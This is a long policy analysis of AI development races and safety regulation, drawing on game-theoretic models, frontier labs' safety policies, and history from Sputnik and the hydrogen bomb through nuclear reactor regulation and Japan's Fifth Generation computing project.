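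In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when rules improve on what developers would do anyway. In their model, an unsafe developer works v times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. If the prize is large and can be reached soon, developers as a group do better by being safe when p > 1 − 1/v. Above that threshold, the risk of losing the prize outweighs the benefit of reaching it v times as fast.

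Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only above a higher threshold, p > 1 − 1/(3v). The 3 arises because an unsafe developer can win three times as much as a safe one. The unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe opponent and half from an unsafe one, 1.5 prizes in all, while the safe developer gets half a prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. At v = 1.5 the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Regulation helps between the two, because developers cut corners although all would be better off if none did. Above 78% they act safely without regulation. Below 33% regulation makes them worse off by slowing progress that is worth the risk.

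In a long race, careful developers tend to do well anyway, and Han and colleagues find conditions in which policy should encourage risk-taking. Their basic model measures welfare as the average payoff to developers. Counting harm to everyone else would presumably widen the range in which regulation helps. To get around the problem of misjudging that range, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes letting developers choose whether to sign a binding safety pledge and punishing only those who sign and break it.

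Oversight also works better when it binds both sides, as in the Richardson example. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, suppose the leader's government requires the leader to choose safety of at least 0.6. The trailing team now wins by choosing safety just under 0.4, so the chance of disaster is still about 60% and the leader has lost. A stricter minimum of 0.8 would lower the chance of disaster to about 40%, but the leader would still lose. If the minimum of 0.6 binds both teams, the leader can raise its own safety to 0.8 without being undercut. The chance of disaster drops to 20%, and both teams are better off than they were without rules.

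### Do the models fit AI?

The arguments above depend on the assumption that safety work slows development. Some safety work makes a product better, since customers want software that does what they ask. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can keep competition from reducing safety. One expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected developers to want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the backlash that would follow.

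Armstrong's formula can include this effect. If safety work wins back half the performance it takes away, a team's score is c − s/2 and the leader can raise its safety level to 2Δ/e. In the first example its safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The objection is therefore strong for precautions such as testing whether a model follows instructions, but weaker for a month's delay to check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because few customers would pay for that check.

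The single-prize models may also exaggerate the stakes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep earning money whether they are ahead or behind, and Ding's history of electricity and machine tools suggests that countries can do well without being first. If winning is worth 1 and coming second is worth 0.8, enmity is 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. Much of the disagreement about racing is over the value of second place, which someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly will put much lower.

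Talking about a race can also help create one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the language of an AI race could encourage corner-cutting and make cooperation harder, even if no race was under way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) cite their point about cooperation in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argued in 2022 that the United States had raced before against opponents who were barely competing. Einstein's warning helped start the American bomb programme, but he later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

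In the formula, rhetoric that raises enmity from 0.5 to 1 halves the leader's safety whenever its lead is below 0.5, so the critics are right that rhetoric affects safety. But R1 would have been just as capable if officials had used calmer language, and officials who play down a real rival can be surprised by it later.

### The case for a large lead

People who favour a faster race can accept Armstrong's formula and still draw the opposite conclusion. If the leader's safety is Δ/e, and a government can do little to reduce e, its enmity with an adversary, then the obvious remedy is to increase Δ, its lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable American lead would leave time to get safety right, whereas a lead of a couple of months would leave almost none.

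The argument is stronger if one side is more careful than the other, a possibility the simple models leave out by giving every team the same attitude to danger. If a careful state would win with safety of 0.9 and a careless one with 0.3, the careful state's victory reduces the chance of disaster from 70% to 10%, so bystanders should want it to win. If the careful state slows down alone and loses, its caution protects nobody. Stafford and colleagues' result about rivals too far behind to win supports the same policy, since such rivals have little reason to take risks.

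The safety argument for seeking a lead depends on the leader using that lead to work on safety. Someone has to judge that a model is too dangerous to release and have the authority to delay it, even as officials and investors point out that the rival is still working. A government that wants a lead for safety's sake therefore needs a strong safety institution before it gets the lead.

A country that wants the safety of a very large lead also has to get one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its benefits may be smaller than supporters think. If both sides speed up, the lead may stay at 0.2 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, which raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. R1 and Kimi K3 suggest that the American lead is hard to widen. Stafford and colleagues also expect the trailing side to gamble when it is capable and hostile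 and only modestly behind. Holding a very large lead is probably safer than a close race, but trying for one and failing could be worse than either.

### Evidence from people and companies

There is little direct evidence on whether a race leads competitors to cut safety. Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of participants play a race game, and their main analysis covered 338 people. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but increased their risk of a setback. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% didn't make players more careful, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either.

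Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had made one in the round before. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns after their planned tests had failed, so the findings need to be replicated. Players in a game also risk much less than a government does. Still, the first pattern is what one would expect if recklessness by one competitor makes its rivals more reckless.

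Company safety policies offer more direct evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Being more protective than a rival is a modest standard. In the first worked example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the trailing team 0.2, so disaster is still more likely than not even though the leader is twice as careful.

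Anthropic made a similar change. Its original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

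Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it commits to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, which makes the policy very close to s = Δ/e. If all relevant competitors have strong protections, Anthropic promises to match or exceed them. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

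These clauses are evidence of what companies expect to do under pressure. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, had not yet arisen. A company might also cite competitors to justify a change it wanted for commercial reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence of how well these measures work over time.

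Some company leaders have said they would rather not race. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that. If they meant it, the problem is more like one of trust than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side would keep to a pause if it could verify that the others were doing the same. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Anthropic's policy proposes that third parties govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough, and that countries harmonise their rules.

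## What did the United States build after Sputnik?

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Within eleven months the United States had a science office in the White House, two new agencies and a law to educate more scientists. None of these had finding or limiting the dangers of rockets as its main purpose. NASA got an outside safety panel only in 1967, after three astronauts died in a fire.

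President Eisenhower met with science advisers on 15 October 1957. On 7 November he named James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as the first presidential science adviser, and by 1 December he also had a President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on 7 February 1958 to run advanced military research, at first mostly on space. Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act, which created NASA, on 29 July and the National Defense Education Act on 2 September.

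### What Eisenhower knew

Sputnik's launch did not surprise President Eisenhower. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces the warnings through CIA records. US intelligence estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do it that year. In May, CIA director Allen Dulles told Eisenhower about activity at a second Soviet missile site, revealed by secret U-2 spy flights over Soviet territory. Sputnik took off from that site five months later, though the CIA did not know the date in advance.

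Eisenhower had also accepted that the Soviets might launch a satellite first. In 1955 his administration chose a navy rocket, Vanguard, to carry the American satellite, although the army had offered one that could have been ready a year sooner. He didn't want the satellite to slow the missile programme. He also wanted a harmless scientific satellite to establish that any country may fly over another in space, because American spy satellites would need that right. Sputnik then passed over many countries, and none made a diplomatic protest. Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles said the Russians had done the United States "a good turn, unintentionally", according to NASA's history of its own origins. CIA officials had correctly warned that coming second would hurt American prestige.

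Whether Sputnik was a capability shock depends on whose expectations are considered. Eisenhower expected a satellite, but most members of Congress had heard nothing about one. Even his own officials learned from the launch, and the National Security Council (1957) minutes for 10 October record Quarles's view that Soviet long-range rocketry was more advanced than the Americans had thought.

U-2 photographs had shown Eisenhower that the Soviets were not far ahead in long-range missiles, but he could not cite them without admitting to the flights, so he tried to calm the country without his best evidence. On 9 October he told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", and in a written *Statement by the President Summarizing Facts* he denied that the satellite programme had ever been a race. In November Allen Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph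 Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower refused.

Eisenhower did more than his public remarks suggested. On 8 October 1957 he asked for an army rocket as a backup to Vanguard. A Vanguard exploded on its launch pad in December, and eight weeks later, on 31 January 1958, the army rocket put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit.

In Congress, Senator Richard Russell said the Soviets now had "the ultimate weapon", though he acknowledged that the CIA had kept senior members informed about Soviet rockets. Senator Stuart Symington wanted a special session and a missile "czar". Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, began planning an investigation on the night of the launch, according to one of his aides. All three were Democrats, and President Eisenhower was a Republican. Aviation Week, a trade magazine, attacked Eisenhower in a series of editorials. The pollster Samuel Lubell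 found no panic among ordinary people, so the alarm may have been strongest among politicians and journalists.

### The Gaither report

The most alarming official document of that autumn, the Security Resources Panel's *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), came from a study that began six months before Sputnik. On 4 April 1957 the National Security Council asked for an assessment of ways to protect civilians in a nuclear war. H. Rowan Gaither was the panel's first chairman, and more than ninety people contributed, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. They paid most attention, however, to whether American bombers could survive a surprise attack. The Gaither report, as it is usually called, reached the council on 7 November, four days after the Soviets put a dog into orbit.

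The panel thought the Soviets might have 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by late 1959. The State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting* lists the panel's recommendations and the departments' replies. The measures the panel considered most valuable would protect and enlarge the American striking force, at a cost of $19 billion over five years. Measures to protect the population, including fallout shelters, would cost another $25 billion. Together they would have averaged almost $9 billion a year, when the whole defence budget was about $38 billion.

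Eisenhower heard the findings three days before the council did. He thought American forces were stronger than the panel indicated, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). He objected to "government by crisis" but conceded that democracies seemed to make this kind of effort only in a crisis. Americans would carry a heavy load for a couple of years, he said, but it was very hard to get them to accept one indefinitely.

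Secretary of State John Foster Dulles objected that the United States would lose its European allies if Americans built themselves shelters that the British and French could not afford. The panel had not dealt with this objection. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) also records Eisenhower warning against both panic and complacency.

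The Defense Department agreed to put more bombers on alert, but it rejected blast shelters for bomber bases and planned to produce 130 ICBMs by mid-1963, not the 600 the panel had recommended. Sputnik had drawn more attention to the panel, but the panel did not get most of the money it sought. On 20 December the Washington Post printed the gist of the secret report, so Eisenhower's critics learned of the panel's warnings but not of the intelligence that made him doubt them.

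### The missile gap

Many Americans now believed in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in ICBMs that already existed or soon would. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history, compares American intelligence agencies' February 1960 forecast with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
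|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

When the agencies issued the forecast, they had not identified a single Soviet ICBM launch site. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev had boasted in February 1959 that his factories were mass-producing the missiles, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in their papers. The Soviets also kept testing the rocket that had launched Sputnik, so analysts assumed they meant to deploy it in large numbers. But Soviet leaders had found it too cumbersome and were waiting for a better one. By October 1963 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had deployed it at only four launchers, all at one complex, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

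A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to complete 30 to 40 missile tests by the summer of 1959. It counted only 25, so it dropped the idea of a Soviet crash programme. But when the new defence secretary said in January 1960 that there was no missile gap, Johnson's committees demanded to know why the administration had changed its yardstick. It seemed to be counting the missiles the Soviets intended to build rather than the number they could build, as it had before. Allen Dulles answered that better evidence had also come in, but the senators did not believe him. Their suspicion was reasonable, since a government that wants to spend less has a motive to find reassuring evidence, though even the new estimate of Soviet missiles was still far too high.

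*Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a declassified recollection, describes how John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a major issue in the 1960 presidential election while newspapers credited the Soviets with hundreds of ICBM launchers. In September 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, mainly because of new intelligence, including satellite photographs. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reports that the Air Force disagreed and still estimated about 50. Its other main finding was that the Soviets had some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries.

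The American build-up continued after the correction, and the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs by 1967. This suggests that people who benefited from the programme had some influence. But the evidence is mixed, because the Air Force had wanted several thousand Minutemen, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave officials new reasons for fear.

### Plans that were waiting

Several of the measures that followed Sputnik had a long history, most clearly the National Defense Education Act. Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, both of Alabama, had wanted federal money for students before the launch, but proposals for federal aid to education had repeatedly failed in Congress. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of Hill's committee, urged Hill to present the plan as a response to Sputnik and later took credit for putting the word "defense" in the act's title. The act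 provided about $1 billion over four years. It is close to a textbook case of what Kingdon calls a policy window, when events give advocates a chance to pass a policy they already favored. Only the act's timing and its emphasis on science, mathematics and foreign languages were plausibly responses to Sputnik.

The science advisory committee also predated Sputnik, but its direct access to the president was a response to the launch. Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, says that President Truman created a Science Advisory Committee in 1951 but never sought its advice, and that its members nearly resigned together. When they met Eisenhower on 15 October 1957, they asked him for a full-time adviser supported by a committee. Time's *Turnabout* pointed out that a few weeks before the appointment, Eisenhower had told reporters he hadn't thought of having such an adviser.

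NASA was created after Sputnik, but its core was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research body founded in 1915, which brought 8,000 employees, three large laboratories and a budget of about $100 million. The committee's leaders began studying a civilian space agency in late 1957, and Eisenhower sent Congress a bill in April 1958. Shanahan (2014) argues in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track* that Eisenhower's space policy was not a reaction to Sputnik. This is convincing for the satellite programme and the right to fly over other countries, which both date from 1955, but much less convincing for the creation of NASA.

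The complaint behind ARPA, that the military services were competing with one another, was older than the agency. About five years before ARPA was created, Eisenhower had considered a single missile programme, but advisers persuaded him that taking the work away from the services would cause delay. After Sputnik, the rivalry seemed to be one reason the United States was losing to the Soviet Union.

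NASA's later size also owed less to Sputnik than is often assumed. The agency's share of federal spending peaked at 4.4% in 1966, when it spent about $5.9 billion, nearly sixty times its predecessor's budget. Most of that paid for the Moon programme, which Kennedy proposed in May 1961, a month after the Soviets had put the first person into space. In October 1957, Arthur Larson, head of the US Information Agency, had suggested that the United States plan to reach the Moon first, but Eisenhower answered that the country could not try to outdo the Russians in every field.

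### What lasted

| Body | Main purpose | Legal basis | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA (1958) | Capability | Act of Congress | Survives |
| ARPA (1958) | Capability | Defense Department directive | Survives as DARPA |
| PSAC (1957) | Scientific advice, including on arms control | President's decision | President Nixon abolished it in 1973 |
| UN space committee (1958–59) | International rules | General Assembly resolutions | Survives |
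| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (1967) | Safety | Act of Congress | All its members resigned in 2003 and NASA appointed new ones |

Both capability agencies, ARPA and NASA, survived, though ARPA lost most of its space work to NASA within about two years. ARPA took on other work, including research on detecting nuclear tests, so an agency created to build capability can also help make restraint possible. The education act faded as a separate programme, but its student loans continued under other names until 2017.

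PSAC was the closest thing to a restraining body that Sputnik produced inside the American government. In early 1958 Killian asked a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe whether the United States could detect Soviet nuclear tests, how the two arsenals compared and what a test ban would do to the American weapons laboratories. PSAC then recommended, with one dissent, that testing should stop in principle and that the two countries should discuss how to monitor a ban. Part of the scientists' argument to Eisenhower was that American weapons were better and a ban would lock in the advantage. Eisenhower adopted the goal but left office without a treaty, and a partial ban followed under Kennedy in 1963.

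The committee's influence depended on presidents who wanted its advice. It weakened after Kennedy, and Rigden thinks a more varied membership also made it less of a team. Under Nixon it questioned whether a planned missile defence system would work, and opposition to a supersonic airliner, another White House project, came from within the committee. Nixon abolished the whole advisory system in early 1973. Congress restored a White House science office by law in 1976, but later science advisers lacked the influence that Killian had, and Rigden judges that they were largely isolated.

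The United Nations set up a temporary committee on the peaceful uses of outer space in December 1958 and made it permanent a year later. This too had a precedent, since Western governments had proposed in August 1957, before Sputnik, that experts study how to inspect space launches. The Soviet Union boycotted the temporary committee, and the permanent one did not meet until late 1961. The permanent committee still became a forum for negotiating the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon. The treaty remains in force, but it has no inspectorate and does not restrict the ICBMs that had made Sputnik frightening, because they only pass through space.

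The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967. On the same day, a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen and closed by a hatch they could not open in time. That August, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review NASA's plans and warn its administrator of hazards. NASA had been working towards Kennedy's deadline of a Moon landing before 1970, and many people blamed schedule pressure for some of the carelessness that led to the fire. If they were right, the space race contributed to the accident that led Congress to create the panel. The panel's record is uneven. Its members resigned after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, when critics complained that it had too little influence. Congress later required it to report every year to lawmakers as well as to NASA.

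### How far the comparison with AI goes

Sputnik shows that an external shock can produce public bodies that last for decades, particularly when staff and plans already exist. The strongest of these bodies built capability. People who think staying ahead is the best protection can point out that the United States took the lead in space and that its spy satellites disproved the missile gap. Those who want oversight can reply that NASA's safety panel was created nearly ten years after the shock, following three deaths. Sputnik is only one case, and Eisenhower's unusual knowledge and temperament make it hard to tell how another president would have responded.

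Sputnik also posed no direct danger, since it could only orbit and transmit a radio signal. Officials feared the missile that had launched it. Claude Mythos demonstrated the dangerous ability directly, which gives advocates of oversight a stronger argument than they had in 1957. A rival's strength is now easier to test, because anyone can download R1, whereas the CIA spent years guessing about Soviet missiles. But it is harder to track how widely a model has spread, because its copies can't be counted by satellite or any other means, as launch sites can.

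The greatest difference is that private companies build the leading American AI models, largely with investors' money and for their own customers, whereas in 1958 the American government paid for the rockets and decided when they flew. It could create NASA, give it the laboratories and later add a safety panel without having to regulate a fast-moving, privately funded industry. An AI counterpart of the NASA panel would need legal access to the companies' models, and it would have little effect unless someone also had the power to make a company wait.

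## What did the nuclear and computing races leave behind?

The United States has an agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that can refuse to let a private utility build a reactor or start one up. But it opened only in January 1975, more than 25 years after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and for much of that time the wish to stay ahead of other countries worked against strict regulation. The computing race of the 1980s left no such agency. Japan announced that it would build machines that could reason, and Western governments and companies spent billions of dollars in response, but Japan never built the machines they feared.

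### The hydrogen bomb

Congress had created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a near-total government monopoly on atomic technology, so the Soviet test of August 1949 raised the question of what the AEC should build next rather than whether to create a new agency. One candidate was the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which uses an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

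The AEC put the question to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. None of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that nobody could be sure a design would work without exploding it. Once a design worked, simply adding cheap deuterium would make the bomb more powerful. The committee expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and saw no way to use it without killing enormous numbers of civilians.

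Members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. Six wanted to renounce it unconditionally. They accepted that the Soviets might build one anyway, but argued that American work on it would not deter them and that the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought the United States would very probably detect preparations that led to a test, even without inspectors.

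In the same report, the committee urged the AEC to look into producing more bomb material and to step up work on battlefield atomic weapons, so it did not oppose a faster nuclear build-up as such.

The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records that the AEC's commissioners, who opposed the hydrogen bomb by three to two, told President Truman that they could not make the final decision themselves. An official present when Truman decided, on 31 January 1950, recalled that he asked whether the Russians could do it and, when told they could, said there was no choice. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said that work on all atomic weapons would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. His order was more cautious than the headlines, since his letter to the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal (Truman,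 1950), told the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible and to settle the pace of the work with the Defense Department. The large sums came in July, two weeks into the Korean War, when he asked Congress for another $260 million for AEC plants in his *Statement by the President Regarding a Request for Supplemental Appropriations* (1950).

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a comparable design three years later. Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the overruled advice to hold back had been basically correct. He thought American atomic bombs would have kept the balance even if the Soviets had gone ahead alone. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken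 American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If both men were right, restraint would have brought no concession from Stalin but would have done the United States little harm.

The General Advisory Committee had a basis in law, direct access to the AEC and some of the country's best physicists, and Truman still rejected its advice. In 1954 the AEC revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the Super counted against him. Later advisers could see that such opposition might be held against them too. The government had no separate agency for limiting nuclear weapons until Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961.

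### One agency with two jobs

Rivalry also shaped civil nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies and made a commercial industry a national goal. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000), written for the NRC by its historian, attributes the urgency of that goal mostly to fear of falling behind other countries. Forecasts at the time showed no immediate need for nuclear electricity. But Britain was making rapid progress, and American officials worried even more that the Soviet Union would win other countries' loyalty by offering them reactors. In 1953, AEC commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race".

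The act made the AEC responsible for both encouraging private reactors and protecting the public from them, on top of its weapons work. AEC officials cared about safety, not least because an accident could have ruined the young industry. But they could show a finished reactor to an impatient Congress, while safety questions were matters of judgement that they could easily assume someone would answer later. Willard Libby, another commissioner, said in 1955 that the great hazard was unnecessary regulation.

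In January 1956, for example, a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony in August, although the AEC was still considering the permit. The AEC refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan, then approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the owners settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. The reactor, Fermi 1, suffered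 a partial fuel meltdown in October 1966, but the public was not harmed.

Strauss's slip angered Congress, whose staff considered splitting the AEC in two. They advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit qualified people. This was a serious objection because the field had few experts, and nearly all of them worked for the AEC or its contractors. Congress settled for smaller reforms in 1957. It made the reactor safety panel the first safety body for civil reactors with its own legal basis, and it required public hearings and the publication of the panel's reports on licence applications. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because the same bill promoted civil reactors by providing $500 million of government accident insurance for each one. Some companies had threatened to stop building reactors without it.

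### Why Congress split the commission

Utilities ordered so many reactors in the late 1960s that the AEC's regulators could not keep up. The regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, while its caseload grew by about 600%. The average construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months in 1970, and utilities complained bitterly. The new reactors were also much larger. Engineers had assumed that the containment building would hold even if the core melted, but at this size they could no longer be certain, so safety depended heavily on the emergency cooling system.

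In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90% of it ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the test did not prove that real cooling systems would fail. According to Walker, the AEC hurt itself by its own conduct. It had moved money from this kind of safety research to its favourite project, the breeder reactor, and now tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that supervised it.

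In July 1971 a federal court held that the AEC's reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, told the nuclear industry that the AEC would now act as a referee and would not fight the industry's political battles. But critics kept saying that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power.

The final push for the NRC came after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, when President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that would concentrate on licensing reactors and, presumably, do it faster. Those who wanted stricter regulation and those who wanted quicker permits could now vote for the same bill. President Ford signed it on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975, alongside a separate agency for energy research, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*. The embargo was an external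 shock, though not a technological one, and it helped create a safety institution mainly because officials hoped to build more reactors.

Separation did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania four years later. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) describes how the accident led to a separate enforcement office within the NRC, among other reforms. Wellock and Boyle add that the NRC survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. Its authority never extended to most of the government's weapons plants, which had no independent safety board until Congress created one in 1988, after Chernobyl and repeated disclosures about contamination at American sites.

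### The pressure to license faster

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) presents nuclear power as a way to free America from dependence on geopolitical rivals and to supply energy to industries such as AI. Trump accused the NRC of guarding against the most remote risks without regard to cost. He told it to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, reduce its staff and cut the reactor safety panel to the legal minimum. He also wrote that its mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power", which restores part of the job that Congress took from the regulator in 1974.

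Congress had already moved in that direction with the ADVANCE Act, which had broad support in both parties and which President Biden signed in 2024. The law directed the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. In The Bulwark's *DOGE Targeting Nuclear Safety Brings Back Memories of Three Mile Island*, the head of an industry association attributes many of the recent changes to that law.

There is a real case for faster approvals. Not building a reactor can mean more pollution from other fuels, which a regulator has little reason to count. The NRC has got faster. In September 2026 it approved construction of a new type of small reactor in 14 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). Trump's main statistic is weaker evidence for speed. Utilities completed 133 of the reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, and two of those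 authorised since. But demand for electricity slowed in the 1970s and building costs soared, and owners abandoned dozens of reactors that they already had permission to build. In 2007 the NRC hired staff to handle expected applications for 29 more reactors, but most of those plans collapsed.

The law that created the NRC has protected the commission's existence better than its independence, which has suffered most. Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, the first time a president had fired an NRC commissioner. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had entered government through Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, told officials that summer to assume the NRC would do whatever they told it. A year later the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a president may remove the heads of independent agencies without cause, as Clark, Cheuk and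 Farah (2026) report in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) think it covers the NRC too.

It is harder to tell whether reactors have become less safe. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 people in 16 months, many of them senior experts, and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. At the same hearing, the chairman, Ho Nieh, promised no rubber-stamping. Most of the outsiders and NRC officials Congress's audit office asked were not worried about safety or delays, but the office thought it was too soon to assess the new procedures. Nilsen reports a proposal to cut annual inspection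 hours by 40%. Inspections could be reduced for years before anyone noticed a difference, so a first year without visible problems is weak evidence either way.

In November 2026 the NRC published a rule that ends automatic reviews of licence renewals by its safety panel, the same panel that objected to the Detroit reactor. The rule also ends the panel's regular reviews of the agency's own safety research, though the commission can still request a particular study, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless serious objections arrive. The wider rewrite of the NRC's rules was also due in November 2026, but Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, reports that Nieh expected it to run well into 2027.

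### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented its Fifth Generation project to foreign visitors in October 1981 and began work the following spring. The first four generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. The fifth was to use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, and eventually to translate languages and hold conversations. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could take the lead in computing from the United States.

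Japan had published a plan but had demonstrated nothing, so strictly speaking this was not a capability shock. People believed the plan because Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in cars and were doing the same in memory chips.

| Programme | Aim | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan, 1982–92) | Computers that reason | About $400 million from the government | Built working machines that industry did not want |
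| MCC (American companies, 1982) | Shared long-term computing research | Members' fees, roughly $60 million a year in the mid-1980s | Members voted to wind it up in 2000 |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (United States, 1983–93) | Machine intelligence for the military | About $1 billion | Missed its main goal, but advanced parallel computing |
| Alvey Programme (Britain, 1983–88) | Joint research by companies and universities | £350 million, of which £200 million was public | No successor of similar size |
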